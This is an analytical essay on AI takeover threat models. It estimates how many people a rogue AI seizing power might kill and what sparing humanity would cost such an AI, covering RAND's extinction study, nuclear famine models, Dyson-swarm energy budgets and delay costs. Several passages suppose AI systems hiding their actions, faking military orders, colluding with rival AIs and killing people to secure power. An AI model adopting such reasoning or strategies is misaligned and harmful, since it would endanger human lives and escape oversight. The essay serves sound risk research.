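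Estimates based on animals depend heavily on which species are used for comparison. About half of all species of very large animals died out shortly after humans arrived, which is an alarming precedent if humans are the right model for superhuman AI. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. The figure falls to about 6% when averaged over all eight, and to about 0.1% over 450 primate species.

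His figures for control and extinction are also closer to each other in the animal comparisons than in his overall results. Over the equivalent of fifty years, his averages for animals are 6.7% of species driven to extinction and 6.0% of resources taken by newcomers. The overall gap comes largely from other comparisons, such as governments and companies, which control 20% of resources on his average.

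None of this evidence measures deaths in a seizure of power. The estimates are not conditional on a takeover, and the animals died out through hunting, disease and competition for land, which resemble the effects of industrial expansion more than those of a coup. Freitas-Groff acknowledges the risk of "reference-class tennis", in which each side of an argument keeps offering comparisons that suit it. Comparisons with coups or the extinction of mammoths could easily be used this way, but he still thinks a collection of comparisons can indicate a reasonable range.

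### The danger of a second superintelligence

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives a reason why even an AI with overwhelming power might kill people. He argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which could threaten the first even if the people themselves did not. The first AI could monitor everyone and stop any such project, but the monitoring would have to work against clever people trying to defeat it. Soares thinks taking people apart for materials would be easier.

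A commenter replied that an advanced AI society could guard people using far less than a trillionth of its resources. It could assign several superintelligent police to each person, and these could also run the person's home and the local infrastructure. The commenter said the energy needed would not be large relative to what human bodies use.

A rough calculation supports the commenter, provided that the AI has already expanded into space. A human body uses about 100 watts. Suppose the guards for each person use ten times as much, or 1,000 watts. For eight billion people:

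8 billion × 1,000 watts = 8 trillion watts

Guarding everyone would take about eight trillion watts. An AI with a Dyson swarm could do this with about two parts in a hundred trillion of the Sun's output, which is about 380 trillion trillion watts. On the day after a takeover, though, the AI would have only the power stations that people had built, and the world now generates less than half of the electricity needed.

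Soares's argument is therefore strongest in the period between the takeover and the growth of a large machine economy. Even then, the AI would have less demanding options than guarding everyone. Building a superintelligence takes advanced chips and a lot of electricity, so the AI could seize the chip factories and large data centres and watch the few people with the relevant skills. These measures would leave some risk, so an AI that cared nothing for people might still decide that killing them was safer. An AI with a small preference for human survival would have to weigh that preference against the remaining risk.

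### Levin's case for few deaths or nearly total death

*John Clark Levin's Shortform* argues that an AI takeover is unlikely to kill a large part of humanity but not all of it, because people would fight back. If machines were about to boil the oceans, people would resist desperately, and they would either defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage or give it a reason to exterminate them. For industry to kill billions as a side effect while the rest survived, the AI would have to disarm humanity almost instantly. It would also have to care enough about people to spare some of them, but too little to mind killing billions.

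*AI 2027* describes another possibility, in which people hand over power gradually and see no reason to fight until they have already lost. Even a lost war need not end in extermination. An AI able to find and kill every survivor could probably disarm them instead, and it might prefer to if it cared even slightly about people. Levin's argument works better for an AI that can win a war but cannot control the losers. Such an AI might kill as many people as it could, but it might also be too weak to reach everyone, which would produce the intermediate death toll that Levin considers unlikely.

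Levin also argues that defences tend to hold until they suddenly fail. During a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories keep deaths low, but if patients overwhelm the hospitals and the factories close, deaths can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy for years, but if the army is defeated, massacres can soon follow. He expects human defences against a hostile superintelligence to fail in the same way.

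A sudden rise in deaths can still leave most people alive. If a disease kills 1% of patients when hospitals are working and 15% when they are not, deaths rise fifteenfold but 85% of patients survive. The number of deaths after a military defeat depends on the victor's aims. In Levin's example, the enemy already wants to exterminate civilians, but a victor who wants workers, or just an end to the fighting, has no reason to do so. When human defences collapse, the number of survivors depends on the AI's goals, so the death toll could be almost anything.

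Levin's third argument is that an AI would kill about half of humanity only if its capabilities and intentions fell within a narrow range. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, roughly half kill everyone on board, and few kill a share such as 35% or 50%, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces forces that some passengers survive and others do not.

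The passengers on an airliner all go through the same crash, but people are spread across the world. If 200 countries of equal size each had an independent 50% chance of losing their entire population, every country would have an outcome as extreme as an airliner's, yet about 95% of the time the death toll would be between 43% and 57% of the world's population. The fates of real countries would be linked if one AI attacked them all at once with the same weapon, and the closer the link, the better the airliner analogy would fit. It fits a worldwide pandemic much better than a series of regional wars.

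An AI might also aim for an intermediate death toll. In the discussion of the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt asks whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's chances of seizing power much more than killing 30%. If killing 30% had already destroyed every army and government able to resist, the AI might gain little by killing more.

Levin adds that a superintelligence could have the power to kill humanity many times over, just as people went from being unable to destroy a city centre quickly to being able to destroy tens of thousands of them within a few decades of Hiroshima. But the nuclear powers have had that ability for decades without using it, although this is partly because they fear retaliation, and an AI with overwhelming power would have less to fear.

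Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh its options carefully, as many analyses assume. He writes that when present-day AIs defy people, they have usually lapsed into a deluded or openly malicious persona. A future AI might therefore try to kill everyone even if doing so would greatly harm its own interests. This is a fair objection to the inequality above, which applies only to an AI that weighs its options consistently. However, an erratic AI would probably find it harder to hide its intentions and carry out a long plan, so its attempt would be more likely to fail.

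Levin is probably right that very low and very high death tolls are more likely than an even spread of outcomes would suggest. But his 8% probability that between 1% and 99% of people would die seems low, because that range includes many kinds of disaster. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive, so a war on that scale between humans and AIs would fall within the range.

### Several rogue AIs and failed attempts

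All of this becomes more dangerous if there are several rogue AIs. Greenblatt argues that even if a typical rogue AI would gain nothing from mass killing, some might be in situations where it would help them. If each had an independent 5% chance of being in such a situation, the chance that at least one of them was would be:

- 5% with one AI
- 40% with ten AIs
- 64% with twenty AIs

One of his readers replied that the power of the leading AI is what matters, because any AI that still had reason to fear humanity would benefit from killing people. If that is true, the number of AIs makes little difference, because even the first would probably kill people.

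Another reader argued that a misaligned AI with rivals may choose a quick, risky plan over a slow, safe one because a rival might seize power first. The reader's example was an AI that starts a nuclear war by breaking into military software or faking orders, after making sure that enough robots and factories would survive for it to rebuild. Greenblatt thought a large nuclear war would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity, and the reader accepted that his own higher figure was out of date.

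Rival AIs may instead cooperate, as the American and Chinese systems do in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* suggests that the two could jointly design a new AI, bound to carry out their agreement, to replace them both. If they reached such a deal before acting against people, they would have less reason to hurry. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one participant expected competing AIs to work together against humans, just as colonial powers overran other peoples while constantly fighting each other. That precedent is not reassuring about the death toll, since the colonial powers' cooperation prevented neither their wars with each other nor their violence against the people they conquered.

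Failed attempts add to the toll because several can come before a successful one. The AIs that try first are likely to be weaker than those that try later, so they have more reason to use violence and less chance of winning. A commenter on Soares's essay thought the first AI to attempt to wipe out humanity might well be unable to do it. Suppose two failed attempts each killed 5% of the people alive at the time, and a later takeover killed 10% of those who remained:

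1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.19

About 19% of people would have died, nearly twice as many as in the successful takeover alone. A failed attempt might also frighten governments into stopping AI development, which would prevent the takeover. The people killed in the failed attempt would then not count towards Greenblatt's conditional estimate.

Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce these deaths even if they did not prevent a takeover. Better defences against pandemics, for example, might make a biological attack less useful to a weak AI and save lives if it tried one anyway.

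## Whether a disaster could kill everyone

Even a takeover that killed billions of people might leave survivors, because people live on every continent and on thousands of islands. Many forecasters think this makes extinction very unlikely, whatever an AI tried to do. Their argument is strong for a disaster that strikes once and then ends, but much weaker if AIs already control the world.

### The argument from numbers and distance

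In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 forecasting contest, each team wrote down the main reasons behind its members' forecasts. Rose Hadshar summarised these reasons with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the contest. One team thought the sheer difficulty of killing people was perhaps the most common argument against extinction by AI. Put together, the teams' reasoning has four premises:

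1. Extinction requires almost complete killing. To get below the contest's threshold of 5,000 survivors, more than 99.99994% of today's population would have to die.
2. Some people live far from everyone else and don't depend on the wider economy. One team counted two million people in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes.
3. An AI would gain little by killing these people. They could not threaten it, and finding them all would be expensive. One team thought an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to exterminate remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate raccoons.
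4. People defend themselves and adapt. Several countries have armed forces spread around the world and under the sea, and people in danger are good at finding ways to stay alive.

The teams concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it made that an explicit goal, and that even then succeeding would be very hard.

A simple calculation shows why distance helps so much. Suppose there are 1,000 isolated communities, and each has only a 1% chance of living through some disaster. If their fates are independent:

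chance that no community survives = 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.00004

That is about one in 23,000, even though the disaster destroys 99% of the communities on average. The calculation fails if the communities' chances of survival are linked. Distance protects people from bombs and from infections that travellers carry, but a large enough change in the air or the climate would reach even the most remote village.

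The third premise is the weakest, because people can die without anyone wanting them dead. Other participants in the contest imagined an AI that removed oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding, or cooled the planet because computers run better in the cold. They also pointed out that an AI might invent technologies nobody has thought of, and that it would need to succeed only once.

### RAND's search for a counterexample

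RAND, an American research organisation, tested the argument in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report of May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to disprove it by analysing how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease or climate change. They considered only whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

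The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI used them all, the explosions could not reach everyone or contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but Vermeer's team thought a deliberate attack could come closer to killing everyone than any natural plague has. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they realised what was happening. Vermeer calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. In the passages of the report that appear in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team is more guarded, writing that it could not determine whether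 this scenario is a likely extinction risk but cannot rule it out.

The team expected people to survive ordinary global warming even if an AI accelerated it, if only by moving towards the poles. But they concluded that deliberately releasing enough of certain industrial gases, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does, could leave no habitable region on Earth. They called this "a true extinction threat" that could potentially falsify the hypothesis, although they added that it is unclear what an AI would contribute.

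These findings are less reassuring than the team's original hypothesis. The researchers set aside only one of the three dangers, and they examined each mostly on its own. They accept that a determined attacker might combine several methods, so that no single one would have to be so close to perfect. They also warn that a surviving population, even one large enough to recover, would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

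*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), a reply posted on LessWrong by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND studied. A commenter answered that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics ought to describe a method that would work. That would be a fair demand in most scientific disputes, but nobody ought to publish a convincing example of how to kill everyone.

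According to RAND, an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these methods:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions from them
- the ability to keep operating without human maintenance

The authors conclude that the attempt would fail without all four. If an AI killed most people while it still depended on them, the power stations and data centres would almost certainly shut down, and the AI would stop working while some people were still alive.

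### Nuclear war and the famine after it

Climate scientists have modelled nuclear war in more detail than any other danger, and their results differ by billions of deaths. In the worst estimates, most people die of hunger. Soot from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight for years, so harvests fail. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after a war between the United States and Russia. They assumed countries would stop trading food with each other.

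A 2018 simulation by Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory produced a much milder result. It modeled a smaller war between India and Pakistan, and most of the soot stayed too low in the atmosphere to cause lasting cooling. Robock and other critics replied that the simulation had too little fuel in the areas that burned. The two sides disagree about how much of a city would burn and how high the smoke would rise, and nobody can test either on the scale of a war. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity. For that to be right, either the milder models must be closer to the truth or governments must handle the food shortage much better than Xia's team assumed.

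None of these models predicts extinction. If five billion people died today, about three billion would be left, many of them in the southern hemisphere, where there would be fewer targets and less cooling.

### The largest losses in history

The models can be checked against history. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. He found that eight famines, five wars and four epidemics each killed at least 1% of humanity within ten years. Eleven of these 17 events have happened since 1500, or about two per century.

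Disasters that kill more people are rarer, roughly in proportion to the death toll. By this rule, a disaster that kills 10% of humanity within a decade happens about once in 500 years, or with about a 5% chance in any 25-year period. The deadliest events on record took longer. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population over several decades.

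The table applies some of these shares to a population of eight billion.

| Event | Share of humanity killed | Survivors if it happened today |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War | about 3% | 7.8 billion |
| Black Death, or the Mongol conquests | about 20% | 6.4 billion |
| War between the United States and Russia, with famine (Xia and colleagues) | more than 60% | about 3 billion at most |
| Toba eruption, about 74,000 years ago (disputed) | 97% | 240 million |
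| RAND's hypothetical pathogen | 99.99% | 800,000 |
| The tournament's threshold for extinction | 99.99994% | 5,000 |

Steinhardt's figure for Toba, a giant volcano in Indonesia, is for a fall in population that the eruption may have caused. Other researchers doubt that the eruption caused a fall nearly that large, because archaeologists have found signs that people in India and South Africa lived through it.

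Past disasters are little evidence of how likely a loss of 20% of people is to grow to 99.99994%. If Steinhardt's rule held up to a loss of 100%, a disaster would kill everyone about once every 5,000 years. Our species has lasted for roughly 300,000 years, so the rule must fail for some larger losses, but the known disasters are too small to show where. The record is also biased towards survival, because nobody would be left to record a disaster that killed everyone. According to *Extinction of the human species*, some cataclysms in Earth's past might have wiped people out if they had happened today.

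### How few people could start again

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Research on small populations supports a similar figure. Conservation biologists have long used the rule of thumb that a population needs about 50 breeding members to avoid severe inbreeding in the short term, and about 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt to change. Both are "effective" numbers, which assume that everyone has an equal chance of having children. In real populations the chances are less equal, so the population usually has to be several times larger.

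Lochran Traill and colleagues reviewed estimates for 212 species in 2007 and found that the typical population needed about 4,000 members to be safe in the long run. Humans may have survived with far fewer. The geneticist Jody Hey estimated in 2005 that the first settlers of the Americas had an effective population of about 70, although their descendants had two largely empty continents to expand into.

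Survivors' chances would depend on where they lived and what they knew how to do, as well as on how many there were. Five thousand people in one farming valley could marry each other and share tools and seed. If the same number were spread evenly over a hundred islands with no boats between them, each island would have fifty people, and one bad harvest or outbreak could kill everyone on an island. People who already live without electricity and imported food would probably do better than a larger group of office workers in a bunker.

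These slow declines matter for takeover estimates because a group that survived the first disaster and then dwindled over ten generations would still die out within Greenblatt's 300-year limit for extinction. But the number of survivors needed is small, which helps the resilience argument, and one well-placed community might be enough if the danger has passed.

### When the danger does not pass

An AI in control of the world could endanger survivors indefinitely, whereas soot eventually settles and an epidemic ends when it runs out of people to infect. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* compares such an AI to a technological civilization, which would keep growing until it ran short of matter and energy. The AI might ignore remote villagers because they were harmless, but its industry could still make the planet too hot or too cold for them.

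If the AI did want the survivors dead, its chance of killing them all would grow over time. If all of the same 1,000 isolated communities lived through the takeover, but the AI then found and destroyed 10% of those remaining each year, about five would be left after fifty years. After a century, the chance that even one was left would be about 3%. A disaster that destroyed 99% of the communities at once would be much worse at the start, but far more likely to leave some people alive in the end.

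Steinhardt's review of animal extinctions suggests why this difference matters so much. Predators rarely wipe out their prey, because when prey become scarce the predators starve and the prey recover. Similarly, a disease that kills too many of its hosts runs out of hosts to infect. Humans were able to hunt large mammals to extinction because they had many other things to eat as each species became scarce. An AI faces the same limit as a predator while it needs people to run its power stations, but it can survive the loss of every human once it has robots to do that work.

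A takeover would also remove most of the obstacles that RAND identified. An AI that already held all power would control the physical systems and would no longer have to hide or persuade anyone. If it had its own workforce, it could also do without human maintenance. Of RAND's four requirements, that would leave only the objective of killing everyone, and even that might be unnecessary. RAND argues that nobody could heat the planet to the point of extinction by accident, because they would have to conceal an enormous industrial effort from people who would otherwise stop it. After a takeover nobody could stop it, so an AI that simply didn't care about the temperature could heat the planet that much without hiding it.

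The Existential Risk Observatory makes a similar point with a historical example. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, or one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants, and the country then surrendered. This figure excludes the soldiers who died in the days of fighting before the bombing. The group argues that once an AI has control, it can bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan". A commenter complained that this unfairly changes the question, because RAND deliberately studied only methods that could kill everyone directly. That is a fair defence of RAND's work, but it also means that the study does not apply once an AI has taken control.

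After the invasion of the Netherlands, the occupiers murdered about 100,000 of the country's roughly 140,000 Jews, far more people than had died in the invasion. This supports the group's argument, because control of the country made mass murder much easier. But the argument has a limit, because who died depended on the occupiers' aims, and most other Dutch people survived because the occupiers did not set out to kill them. AISafety.info accepts that people might survive a superintelligence that cared about them just a little, perhaps as the result of a deal.

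Participants in the tournament seem to have recognised that AI differs from other dangers. For AI, the superforecasters' median chance of extinction by 2100 was about 1/6 of their median chance of a catastrophe. The fraction was about 1/54 for nuclear war and 1/80 for engineered pathogens. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this may be because an AI can deliberately hunt down survivors.

### Which estimates this affects

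The resilience argument applies best to failed attempts at takeover. If people defeat the AI, or it breaks down because it has killed the workers it depended on, the result is a one-time disaster such as a war or an epidemic. The nuclear models, the historical record and RAND's study all concern such disasters, and they suggest that a failed attempt could kill between almost nobody and several billion people but would very probably leave enough survivors for humanity to recover. The main exception is disease, which RAND could not rule out as a cause of extinction.

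The argument also gives some reason to lower the chance of extinction during a successful seizure of power, which Greenblatt puts at 5% in his notes for Redwood Research. Even cutting that figure to zero would lower the total chance of extinction by only about four percentage points. Expected deaths would hardly change, because the argument applies only to the last few thousand people.

In Greenblatt's estimate, most of the chance of extinction comes from industrial expansion after the AIs have won. Human toughness would make little difference if that expansion boiled the oceans. It might matter if the expansion stopped short of that, or if the AIs protected only a few people.

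Therefore, forecasters who give extinction a low probability mainly because remote communities are hard to reach also have to explain why an AI with complete control, and centuries to use it, would leave those communities a habitable place.

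## What it would cost an AI to leave humans alive

An AI that spared people would have to keep Earth habitable, which would slow down a fast-growing machine economy. Greenblatt and Christiano both estimate that the AI would lose a billionth or less of everything it could ever obtain, nearly all of it through delay. Their estimates are reasonable for a patient AI without rivals, but an AI that was in a hurry or racing against rivals would lose far more.

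### Why industry would kill people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI would not have to choose between Earth and the Sun. It would harvest the Sun, and it would also harvest plants and animals whenever they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. He is replying to people who expect such an AI to leave humanity alone because Earth has so little of the solar system's energy.

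All the plants, animals and microbes on Earth contain roughly 2 × 10²² joules of chemical energy, about as much as the sunlight that reaches the planet in a day and a half. The Sun emits that much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so Christiano is right to call the gain from using it a rounding error for an AI with access to space. The energy would matter more in the first months after a takeover, because it could run the present world economy for about thirty years. An AI that had only human-built power stations might find forests worth burning.

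Christiano thinks the side effects of rapid industrial growth, especially damage to the climate, are a more important danger than the loss of sunlight. Cleaner technology could reduce some side effects, such as smoke and toxic waste, but nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, even if it comes from a clean fusion reactor. Solar panels on the ground mostly avoid this problem because the sunlight they catch would have warmed the planet anyway, but enough of them would cover the land people need for food.

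### The heat limit

About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach Earth. The planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and the power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Suppose Earth absorbed all this sunlight and machines added a further share x as waste heat. With an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C), the eventual warming would be:

warming = 288 × [(1 + x)^¼ − 1]

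If x is 1%, the warming is about 0.7 °C. But Earth reflects about 30% of its sunlight, so the same waste heat would be a larger share of what it absorbs, and the warming would be closer to 1 °C. Feedbacks would add to this, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and water. For carbon dioxide, climate scientists expect feedbacks to multiply the initial warming by two or three.

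People now use about 20 trillion watts, so energy use would have to double between six and seven times to reach 1% of the heat the Sun supplies. After about 13 doublings, machines would release as much heat as the Sun supplies, and the formula gives a warming of 54 °C. If the machine economy doubled every year, the first six years would add about half a degree and the last three more than 40 °C, although the oceans would delay some of the warming. Crops and people would die well before the thirteenth doubling, without the AI intending to kill them.

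In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt mentions boiling the oceans as one way industry might kill everyone. Boiling them dry would take around 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules, which is nearly 700 years of the sunlight that reaches Earth but only about ten seconds of the Sun's total output. An AI could therefore boil the oceans quickly only if it brought in energy on the scale of a Dyson swarm or released a comparable amount from nuclear fuel. Far less energy would kill everyone outside a shelter.

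Heat also limits what an AI can build on Earth, since its machines would eventually overheat. In space it can keep adding surfaces that radiate heat away. Fuel is another limit, because fusing all the heavy hydrogen in the oceans would release only about as much energy as the Sun emits in half a day. A big enough expansion therefore has to move into space eventually to use the Sun's energy, though it might ruin Earth first.

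### A swarm made from Mercury

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe how a civilization could build a Dyson swarm by taking Mercury apart. They wanted to show how easily aliens could have reached our galaxy. They calculated that about six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to launch probes towards every galaxy within reach, so building the swarm would take far longer than launching the probes.

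Their swarm consists of thin mirrors that circle the Sun at about Mercury's distance and concentrate light on power stations. They make five assumptions:

- Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the light that the collectors catch becomes useful power at Mercury.
- A tenth of that power lifts material into space, and the rest goes into processing or is lost.
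- Turning the material into working collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years.
- Half of Mercury's mass is suitable for collectors.

The first square kilometre of collectors receives about nine billion watts of sunlight. A thirtieth of this, 0.3 billion watts, goes into lifting material. Lifting takes about nine million joules per kilogram, so this is enough for 33 kilograms a second. If half of the material becomes mirror, at just under four kilograms per square metre, five years of lifting supplies about 670 square kilometres of new collectors, which then power the lifting of far more material.

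The machines finish dismantling Mercury after 31 years and 85 days, removing most of its mass in the last four years. Armstrong explains in *The far future of intelligent life* that even an inefficient loop will work as long as it feeds itself. He guesses that humanity could build the first square kilometre in about 15 years if the whole world wanted to.

People on Earth would notice very little for three decades. Lifting all of Mercury's material against the planet's gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. Only a thirtieth of the captured light goes into lifting, so the collectors have to catch 5.4 × 10³¹ joules, or about 40 hours of the Sun's output. Spread over the last four years of dismantling, that is about 0.1% of the Sun's light, so Earth would still have almost all of its sunlight when the last of Mercury was removed. The material lifted in years 27 to 31 would take another five years to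 become working mirrors, so most of the darkening would come between about year 32 and year 36.

The schedule may be too fast. The Quantum Milkman's *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* is a critique of the calculation, and heat does look like the calculation's weak point. If nine tenths of the power delivered to Mercury became heat there, the planet would have to radiate about 1.3 × 10²³ watts during those four years. Its surface would need to reach roughly 13,000 °C, more than twice as hot as the Sun's. The machines would have to slow down enormously unless they did most of the processing in orbit or spread the rock out before working on it. However, much of the 31 years comes from the five-year wait for each batch, which better machines might shorten.

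Soares expects Earth to freeze once an AI encloses the Sun. Whether it does depends on how the AI uses the energy. A swarm that uses the energy near the Sun has to radiate it away as waste heat, so Earth would still receive about as much energy as before, but as infrared. Plants cannot grow on infrared, so people would lose their harvests whether or not the planet froze.

### How much sunlight people need

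An AI could let Earth's share of the light through. Earth has a radius R of 6,371 kilometres and orbits at a distance d of 150 million kilometres. It blocks a disc of area πR², while the Sun's light at that distance spreads over a sphere of area 4πd²:

Earth's share = πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. Letting through exactly that much light would be awkward, because mirrors at Mercury's distance circle the Sun every 88 days and would keep passing in front of Earth. Each mirror could turn edge-on at the moment it got in the way. A simpler rule would have every mirror turn edge-on whenever it crossed the plane of Earth's orbit, wherever Earth happened to be. That would leave a fixed gap all the way around the swarm. If the gap were as wide as Earth looks from the Sun, its share of the sphere would be:

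fixed gap = (2πd × 2R) ÷ 4πd² = R ÷ d = 4 × 10⁻⁵

Under the simpler rule, the AI gives up nearly 100,000 times as much light as Earth receives. Even this figure is too low for a swarm at Mercury's distance, because it treats the Sun as a point. The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and Earth receives light from the Sun's whole face. A fixed gap that let all this light through would cover about 0.7% of the sphere. But most of the light passing through the gap would miss Earth, and collectors further out could catch it.

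Humans could survive on much less sunlight than Earth naturally receives. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion human bodies, at 100 watts each, need 800 billion watts. The table compares this with the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Its second row assumes that crops turn 1% of the light they receive into food.

| What the AI would provide | Power in watts | Share of the Sun's output |
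|---|---|---|
| The energy that human bodies use | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Light to grow that much food | 8 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| All the sunlight that Earth now receives | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A fixed gap, if the Sun were a point | 1.6 × 10²² | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A fixed gap for the Sun's real width | 3 × 10²⁴ | 0.7% |

A gap would not help if the AI took the Sun apart. *On Eating the Sun* predicts that this will happen within 10,000 years, because the Sun contains most of the matter within four light years and an advanced AI could turn that matter into computers. People would then need artificial light. An AI that could convert matter entirely into energy could replace all of Earth's sunlight by using about two kilograms of matter per second. To keep Earth intact, the AI would also have to leave the planet's mass unused, which is about three millionths of the Sun's.

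Even the largest of these losses is tiny for an AI that can travel between galaxies, because the reachable universe contains at least 10²¹ stars. Greenblatt argues that an AI could permanently give people a whole star using far less than 10⁻²⁰ of all galactic resources. He adds that this applies only to patient AIs with no special preference for resources near Earth.

### The cost of delay

Greenblatt thinks the main cost of sparing people is that the AI would start its expansion later. The universe is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so distant galaxies are constantly passing beyond the range of anything that leaves from here. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that even a signal travelling at the speed of light could now reach only galaxies within 16.5 billion light years. That radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Because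 volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share of the volume lost each year is about three times the share of the radius:

share lost per year = 3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) = 1 in 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion and puts the loss at about three galaxies a year out of 20 billion. These are averages. Galaxies bound together by gravity pass out of reach together, so a particular month's delay might lose nothing or a whole cluster.

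Slower spacecraft would reach fewer galaxies, but each year of delay would lose almost the same proportion of them at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. Ord estimates that the loss would be only about 0.02% after a million years and 20% after a billion. By his figures, a year's wait would make up for the loss if it made the spacecraft faster, or the project likelier to succeed, by just one part in five billion. These figures assume the standard model of cosmology, and the limits on what can be reached might not apply if the expansion of space stopped accelerating.

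Suppose an AI pauses its expansion for one month while it moves people into shelters:

share lost = (1 ÷ 12) × (1 ÷ 5 billion) = 1 in 60 billion = 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹

Greenblatt guesses that shelters would probably cause a delay of less than a month, and very likely less than a year. He thinks keeping Earth intact, with more of the early growth in space, would cause a delay of less than three years, and probably less than one. The table converts these delays, and some shorter and longer ones, at Ord's rates.

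| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Average number of galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 0.02 |
| One month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.25 |
| One year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 |
| Three years | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 |
| Five years | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 15 |

Greenblatt's figure of less than a billionth for keeping Earth intact therefore agrees with his guesses about delay. In his comment on Soares's essay, Christiano gives a range of one part in a trillion to one part in a billion, which corresponds to delays of two days to five years. He guesses that keeping Earth livable would cause a delay closer to a month than a year.

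The figure for uploads is less certain. In his notes, Greenblatt suggests that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, far less than keeping their bodies alive. To stay within that figure at Ord's rate, the AI would have to collect and scan eight billion people in under two days. In the discussion below the notes, Greenblatt says that the delays for uploads and for shelters seem comparable, since either way the AI has to reach everyone before the environment kills them. If so, uploading people would save the AI little, whether or not uploads count as survivors.

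Sheltering everyone in a month would mean moving about 270 million people a day, some twenty times as many as the world's airlines carry. Greenblatt answers that the AI could first expand at full speed until it had plenty of machines, then build the shelters and pause only as long as necessary to get people inside. Even if the delay were a hundred times longer than the month he estimates, or about eight years, the loss would still be under two billionths.

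An AI might also spare people by using less of Earth, which would leave it with a smaller industry to grow from. If industry grows exponentially, the resulting delay depends on how fast it doubles:

delay = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ share of industry kept)

An AI that gives up half of its industry falls behind by one doubling time. If it limited its waste heat on Earth to 1% of sunlight instead of 100%, it could build only a hundredth as much before moving into space, which would put it 6.6 doublings behind. If its industry doubles every year, the delay is 6.6 years and the loss is a little over a billionth. To keep the delay below Greenblatt's three years, its industry would have to double about every five months.

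That is close to a worst case, because an AI would not need a vast industry on Earth before it left. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm grows from one square kilometre of panels. Faster growth would also shorten the delay from sparing humans. Christiano says that people who expect AI to improve extremely suddenly, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, should expect the delay to last hours or days.

### Whole galaxies

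A reader of the Redwood Research notes objected that if preserving Earth means giving up one galaxy in a billion, the AI still loses an entire galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars. Even a month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy on average, which is about 25 billion stars, or three for each person saved.

Another reader estimated how much computing power an AI would give up by keeping humans alive. He assumed that each person needs 8,000 kilograms of matter to live in minimal comfort, and that a near-perfect computer could perform 10³⁵ operations per second per kilogram. If used for computing instead, the matter needed for one person could do as much computation in one second as all of today's computers could do in about three billion years. But the matter needed for all eight billion people would be only about three parts in 10¹⁷ of the Sun's mass.

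Both ways of counting are correct. Greenblatt accepts that the amount given up is very large in absolute terms, but he defines slight caring as a willingness to give up a fixed fraction of one's resources, whatever else that fraction could be used for. An AI that compared each galaxy with the people it could save might decide differently.

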